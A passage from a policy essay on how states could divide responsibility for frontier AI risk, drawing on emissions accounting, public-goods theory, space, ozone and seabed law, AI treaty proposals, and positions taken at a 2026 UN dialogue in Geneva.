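If the developer, compute and usage rules all applied in full to the invented case, Britain, Norway and Switzerland would each be liable for the whole model. Together they would owe 300% of the charge. A weighted sum prevents this, because each measure counts the model once and the weights total 100%. With equal weights, each state would owe a third, regardless of how much it gained from the model or could have done to make it safer.

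Researchers who study emissions have a more systematic way to split such a charge. In 2007 Manfred Lenzen, Joy Murray, Fabian Sack and Thomas Wiedmann proposed *shared responsibility*, in which every firm in a supply chain keeps responsibility for part of the emissions and passes the rest to its customer. The share it keeps is its value added divided by its net output. For example, a steelworks that emits 100 tonnes and creates 40% of the value of its steel keeps 40 tonnes and passes 60 to the buyer. Final consumers get whatever is left. Every tonne counts exactly once, and everyone along the chain has some reason to reduce emissions.

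For the model, using invented numbers, the method could start with a charge of 100 at the Norwegian data centre. The centre spends most of its revenue on chips and electricity and creates 30% of the value of what it sells, so Norway keeps 30 and passes 70 to the company in London. The company creates 60% of the value of its sales, so Britain keeps 42 of the 70 and the remaining 28 go to Switzerland, assuming the Swiss firms sell only to Swiss customers.

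This split is neater than three full charges, but it depends on earnings rather than control. Suppose the company doubles its prices without losing customers. Its costs fall from 40% to 20% of its revenue, so it creates 80% of the value. Britain's charge rises to 56 and Switzerland's falls to 14, although the model is as dangerous as before. The company could also move part of the charge to Ireland by booking its profits in an Irish subsidiary. Norway's charge would be small if its data centre earned little, even though Norway could still switch the machines off.

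The method also leaves out supplier states. It starts where the emissions occur and passes responsibility only towards the customer, so the Netherlands, whose machines print the chips, would owe nothing. A version based on income would include the Netherlands because it assigns emissions to those who earn money by supplying polluting industries, but someone would then have to decide how to combine the two versions.

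The method fails when a developer publishes a model's weights for free, because there are no sales to divide its value added by. A fixed split could assign half to the home state and half to the states where people run the copies, but this would require knowing where those copies are.

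## Whether AI risk divides into shares, and duties assigned by role

Formulas for shares treat risk as an amount that states can divide. That works for carbon dioxide, because a tonne from Norway warms the planet as much as a tonne from Britain and the damage depends on the total. But one badly run laboratory might be enough to cause an AI catastrophe, even if those in twenty other countries were careful. If so, it may make more sense to give states duties that fit their roles, such as licensing developers or inspecting data centres, than to give them percentages.

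### Sums, weakest links and best efforts

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a round island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so building higher than the neighbours adds no protection. Hirshleifer called this a *weakest-link* good. Most public goods depend instead on the sum of everyone's contributions. For *best-shot* goods, only the largest single effort counts.

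Scott Barrett, another economist, applied these distinctions to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Each country's emissions cuts add to the total. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest effort, because the virus could spread again from the last country that had it. Deflecting an asteroid would take one successful mission, whoever flew it.

AI risk has elements of all three. Losses from AI-assisted fraud roughly add up across countries. If three countries hold copies of the same secret model, a thief only needs to break into the worst-guarded site. A reliable method of controlling very capable systems would be a best-shot good, since one research group could find it for everyone. Developers elsewhere would still have to use it.

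The World Internet Conference argues that a regulatory gap in a single country could grow into a global risk. It calls this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. The argument is plausible for stolen or misused models, but the conference does not estimate how much of AI risk works this way.

### An example with three host states

Suppose that three states host frontier AI and that, over some period, their chances of causing a global catastrophe are 5%, 5% and 1%. These numbers are invented, and nobody can currently estimate the real ones. If the chances are independent, the world escapes only if all three states avoid a catastrophe, so the joint risk is

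1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99) = 10.7%

| What the states do | Joint risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.7% |
| The 1% state eliminates its risk | 9.8% |
| One of the 5% states eliminates its risk | 6.0% |
| All three halve their risk | 5.4% |
| The 1% state and one 5% state eliminate their risk, and the other 5% state does nothing | 5.0% |

If one of the 5% states does nothing, the joint risk stays at 5% or more, however careful the other two are at home. If the figures are annual, that state alone creates a 40% chance of catastrophe over ten years. A formula that assigned the state 45% of the duty would not lower that chance if the state ignored its assignment, even if the others carried out theirs perfectly.

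But the example also shows that the objection to shares can go too far. The three chances add up to 11%, close to the joint risk, because small independent risks are nearly additive. If a court somehow knew these figures, it could say that each 5% state contributes a little under half of the danger. It could even set a risk budget of 6%, and the other two states could then make up for one negligent state that stayed at 5% by cutting their combined risk to about 1%.

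A limit of 1% would rule this out, since the negligent state would exceed it by itself. Climate policy has a similar difficulty when the goal is zero emissions. But other countries can compensate for one that keeps emitting by removing carbon dioxide from the air, whereas no state can offset another's risk by bringing its own chance of causing a catastrophe below zero. So AI risk is harder to divide mainly if the world can tolerate very little of it. That seems true for the risk of human extinction, but it is less clear for the risk of an attack on a power grid.

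The result changes if the risks are not independent. Suppose the two states with a 5% risk each run the same model, and a hidden flaw would cause a disaster in both or in neither. The joint risk is then about 6%, and it stays there if only one of them fixes the flaw. This is much closer to Hirshleifer's sea wall. Models with public weights make shared flaws more likely, because developers in many countries build on the same few systems.

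The other states can still reduce the risk from the negligent one by preparing for its failure, for instance by stockpiling vaccines or repairing software. If such defences stopped half of all failures from becoming catastrophes, a 5% risk would fall to 2.5%. They can also put pressure on the state or pay it to improve. Strict rules at home, however, may raise the negligent state's risk above 5% if they drive developers there, an effect known as leakage.

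### What states can still divide by amount

Even if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, states can divide the cost of preventing it by percentage, without knowing who causes how much risk. If an international inspection agency cost $500 million a year, the United States would pay $110 million and Switzerland about $5.1 million under the current UN scale.

How much each state pays and where the money goes are separate questions. In the example, eliminating the risk in one 5% state lowers the joint risk by 4.7 percentage points, five times as much as eliminating it in the 1% state. Most of the money should therefore go to the riskier states, unless reducing risk there costs more than five times as much. If a 5% state is poor, the others would do well to pay for its inspectors. This helps if the government lacks the means to regulate, but much less if it wants the laboratory to stay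 unregulated.

States can divide research in a similar way, though ten governments that each fund a tenth of a project may achieve less than one well-equipped institute. They can also share the cost of monitoring, but they can't leave a tenth of the sites uninspected if one state doesn't pay its share.

Compensation can also be divided. The World Internet Conference lists the York–Antwerp Rules, which shipping companies use to share certain losses at sea, among its precedents for settling disputes over AI. If a captain throws one merchant's cargo overboard to save the ship, everyone whose property survived contributes in proportion to its value. Under a similar rule for AI, the countries that benefited could compensate one that halted a dangerous but profitable training run. The conference doesn't work out such a scheme. One flaw is that a government could start dangerous projects in order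 to be paid for stopping them.

### Liability for launching states

Space law assigns duties by role. The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes a *launching state* liable for damage. A state is a launching state if it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, so several states can qualify for the same launch. If the object causes damage on the ground, the injured state doesn't have to prove fault and can claim the full amount from any of the launching states, which then divide the cost among themselves.

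If the definition were applied to the invented case, with a training run in place of a launch, Norway would qualify because it provides the territory. Britain would qualify if "procures" covered orders placed by private companies. Space lawyers disagree about whether it does, so an AI treaty would have to specify this. Switzerland would not qualify merely because Swiss firms bought access to the finished model, but it might if a Swiss bank had commissioned the training.

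If the model then helped someone shut down the Swiss power grid, Switzerland could claim all its losses from Britain or Norway, without waiting for them to agree on percentages. It could recover those losses only once, so three states would not each pay in full for one model. Britain and Norway would have a reason to agree on a split in advance, which the convention permits.

The weakness of this approach is that compensation comes only after the damage. Liability can make governments more careful, but compensation is useless after human extinction, and a large enough catastrophe could exceed what any state can pay. Proving the cause would also be harder with AI, because a pathogen would not usually carry evidence of which model had helped to design it. By contrast, nobody doubted the source of the radioactive debris that the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 scattered over northern Canada in 1978.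 Even so, Canada settled for three million of the roughly six million Canadian dollars it had claimed.

### Extra time for poorer states

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, gave states the same goal but different deadlines. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years. Under later amendments, developed countries had to stop using most chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Richer parties pay into a fund that helps the others comply, and they divide the cost using the scale that sets UN members' dues. China and India joined only after governments agreed in 1990 to create the fund.

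Giving countries extra time to phase out CFCs works because damage to the ozone layer adds up, so a small country that used them for another ten years did a small amount of extra damage. The same argument supports later deadlines for rules on ordinary uses of AI, such as a requirement to document the software a tax office buys. It doesn't support a ten-year exemption for training frontier models, because an exempt country could attract the laboratories that the treaty was meant to control.

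The 0.3-kilogram limit suggests a way around this. A country lost its extra time if its use of the chemicals grew too large. An AI treaty could give a country extra time only as long as no frontier model was trained or run there. A state that approved a huge data centre for such models would take on the full duties immediately, however poor it was.

### Equal care from small sponsors

Deep-sea mining law has dealt with a problem much closer to that of AI developers who move abroad. A private company may mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it. In 2008 the Pacific island states of Nauru and Tonga sponsored applications by mining companies. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that Nauru had fewer than 10,000 people and an annual output of $34 million. Before going further, Nauru asked the International Seabed Authority to seek an opinion on how much a sponsor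 might have to pay. According to ASIL, Nauru argued that unlimited liability would effectively exclude developing countries from seabed mining.

The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) held in *Responsibilities and obligations of States sponsoring persons and entities* (2011) that the general rules on sponsors' responsibility and liability apply equally to developed and developing states. Otherwise, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones to benefit from weaker controls. The Chamber warned against sponsoring states "of convenience", by analogy with the flags of convenience that shipowners use to avoid stricter rules.

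Nauru faced the same rules as other sponsoring states, but its liability was limited. A sponsor has to use due diligence, which means adopting suitable laws and enforcing them. It is liable only if it fails in its own duties and the failure causes damage. The Chamber also accepted that the precautionary approach may require more of a state with better science and technology, because the Rio Declaration ties precaution to states' capabilities. It recognised that some victims might get nothing if the company couldn't pay and the sponsor had met its duties, and suggested a trust fund to compensate them.

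For AI, this is probably the most useful of the three precedents. Under it, a state that offered to host a frontier laboratory but said it was too poor to supervise one could ask for money and foreign inspectors, but not for a lower standard of care. In the three-state example, a lower standard for the 1% state might soon turn it into a 5% state. Nauru's concern remains partly justified, though, because equal duties can exclude countries that cannot afford a competent regulator unless others help pay for one.

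The full tribunal has since made more use of differentiation in its advisory opinion on climate change, which refers to common but differentiated responsibilities at least eight times, according to Völkerrechtsblog. The two opinions are compatible because emissions come from every economy and do harm in aggregate, while a mine is a hazardous project that a state can decline to sponsor. In this respect, training a frontier model is more like opening a mine than emitting greenhouse gases.

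### How AI proposals divide the duties

Proposals for AI treaties rarely refer to these precedents, but they face the same choice between uniform and differentiated duties. The strictest is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews existing ideas and proposes a treaty that would permit advanced development under supervision. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, would limit binding rules to extreme risks and combine them with help for countries that lack AI. All three come from private organisations or individual authors, and none is law.

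| Proposal | What triggers the main duties | How states' positions differ |
|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | Training above 10²² operations (report) or 10²⁴ (ban), and clusters stronger than 16 H100 chips | Same limits for all parties; states outside the treaty get no AI chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Training above a compute threshold | National AI safety institutes oversee audits and can pause development |
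| Stauffacher | Training above 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, combined with demonstrated capability | Same safety rules for all; poorer states get help with access |
| World Internet Conference | Development level, technological capacity and governance foundation | Different responsibilities for different states |

The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would make every party ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, including runs by private companies. Parties would also have to move any group of AI chips more powerful than sixteen H100s into declared facilities within 120 days and admit inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover far more than the largest companies. In the invented case, the treaty would bind both Britain and Norway, and neither could use the other as an excuse.

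Uniform limits still produce very unequal work. The United States would have to declare and consolidate millions of chips, while a country without a large cluster would have almost nothing to do. The limits would also stop some fairly modest projects. Training the largest version of Apertus took almost seven times the permitted amount of compute, so Switzerland could not train a successor of that size without an exemption, which would require a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council. The draft applies percentages only to the new agency's budget, which parties would share on a scale derived from the UN's.

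This design addresses the weakest-link problem by denying chips to states that refuse to join and committing parties to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop development in those states. It depends on the governments that control the chip supply agreeing to enforce it. The draft's authors acknowledge that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and they describe most of their numbers as guesses.

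The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would deal with a careless state differently, by letting an international network of AI safety institutes pause development there. They cite examples of such institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. A host state without an institute would have to rely on foreign auditors. The audits are also limited, because current tests cannot certify that a system is safe, as the British institute has acknowledged. An institute could order a pause after finding a danger, but finding none would be weak evidence that the system was safe.

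Some of the plans that Scholefield and colleagues review would move the most advanced work into a single international laboratory, so that host states would not have to divide supervision among themselves. One plan sets the threshold at 10²³ operations and another at 10²⁴. In the three-state example, a joint laboratory as risky as one of the 5% states would roughly halve the total risk if the other sites closed. Governments could then divide the laboratory's costs by percentage, but agreeing on who controls it would be harder.

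Stauffacher compares the binding part of his plan to the rules for global banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on common standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left the rest of banking regulation to each country. For AI, safety rules would depend on "what systems can do, not who built them". Stauffacher thinks rivals could accept this because it treats American and Chinese models alike. His rules would start at a threshold 100 times higher than that of the ban in the superintelligence draft, so they would not cover Apertus, but they could also miss a smaller model designed for a dangerous task.

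The other half of Stauffacher's plan is help with access, including regional computing centres and money for adapting open models to local needs. He compares the bargain to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised help with peaceful technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons, and warns that many developing countries think the promise was poorly kept. There is also some tension between the two halves of the plan, because better access to compute gives more countries the means to train or modify models, so there may be more places where something could go wrong. Limiting the help to models well below the threshold would reduce that risk but make the offer less attractive.

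The World Internet Conference goes furthest in differentiating states' responsibilities, citing as models the UN climate convention and the special treatment of developing countries in trade law. This is hard to reconcile with its own "barrel effect", the idea that a gap in any country can endanger everyone. If that is true, a country with weak institutions needs at least as much protection against failure as a country with strong ones. The conference could resolve the conflict by varying payments, deadlines and assistance by country while keeping one standard for frontier models. Its proposal to make leading developers responsible for assessing those models is a step in that direction, but the conference doesn't say whether a developer in a poorer country would face the same standard.

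### What states said in Geneva

Governments discussed AI at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the co-chairs' four areas of emerging agreement, which include human rights and the need for cooperation, but none of the four divides duties among states.

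Several poorer countries asked for different treatment. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Chad called for "differentiated collaboration" that takes account of each country's means and helps those with modest infrastructure. Indonesia rejected a single model for all and summed up its position as "capacity before compliance". Malawi complained that it had to meet the same high standards as richer countries without their scale, and so had to choose between taking unacceptable risks and falling behind.

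These statements could mean that poorer states should owe less, or that they should get more help to meet the same duties. The Montreal Protocol did both, by giving developing countries extra time as well as money. Malawi asked for investment in energy, computing power and skills, which fits the second meaning better. Indonesia's slogan sounds more like a request for time. Neither government was discussing whether a frontier laboratory on its territory should face weaker safety rules, so their remarks don't amount to a rejection of common standards for such laboratories.

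The Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, took a similar position. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) accepted transparency, accountability and human oversight as essential, but said these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support". The bloc asked for finance, technology transfer and respect for national policy space, and did not use the word "differentiated". At the same meeting, China presented itself as a pioneer in helping other countries build AI capacity and defended their right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of the ambassador's remarks (2026).

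Dividing duties simply between developed and developing states would work badly for AI because of China's position. China joins the developing countries in UN negotiations, yet by Akimitsu's count Chinese organisations released 48% of the frontier models of 2025. A rule that gave developing states lighter duties could therefore exempt almost half of frontier development from the full duties. Duties based on role would avoid this. China would have the same duties as the United States where it licenses developers or hosts data centres, and it could still support poorer countries' claims for assistance.

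The United States opposed binding duties of either kind. Its representative told the meeting that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was "the only AI security approach agile enough", according to the United Nations transcript. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a presidential order from the month before the meeting that lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access before a release and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The American position is a more serious obstacle than the disagreement about poorer states, because a treaty without the United States would omit the most important home and host state, where most of the world's known AI computing power is located.

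Others were more open to common rules. In his opening speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" (United Nations, *Setting the Scene* transcript). In its *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* statement (2026), the European Union warned of a race to the bottom. The Netherlands wanted national frameworks to work together but did not want a single global rulebook. Bahrain announced early work towards a study for a global AI treaty but did not say what duties the treaty might contain.

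The clearest call to apply the climate principle to AI came from two networks of civil-society organisations, which have 45 and 26 members according to CADE. They asked that "common but differentiated responsibilities" between developed and developing countries guide international cooperation on AI. Third World Network reports that they wanted global commitments to support locally led AI in the South. They used the principle mainly to decide who should pay for development, whereas the Strasbourg court used it to establish that every state has a duty to reduce harm.

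Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A treaty that imposed only safety duties would therefore probably attract few of the governments that need help, which supports Stauffacher's case for negotiating safety and capacity-building together. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised another.
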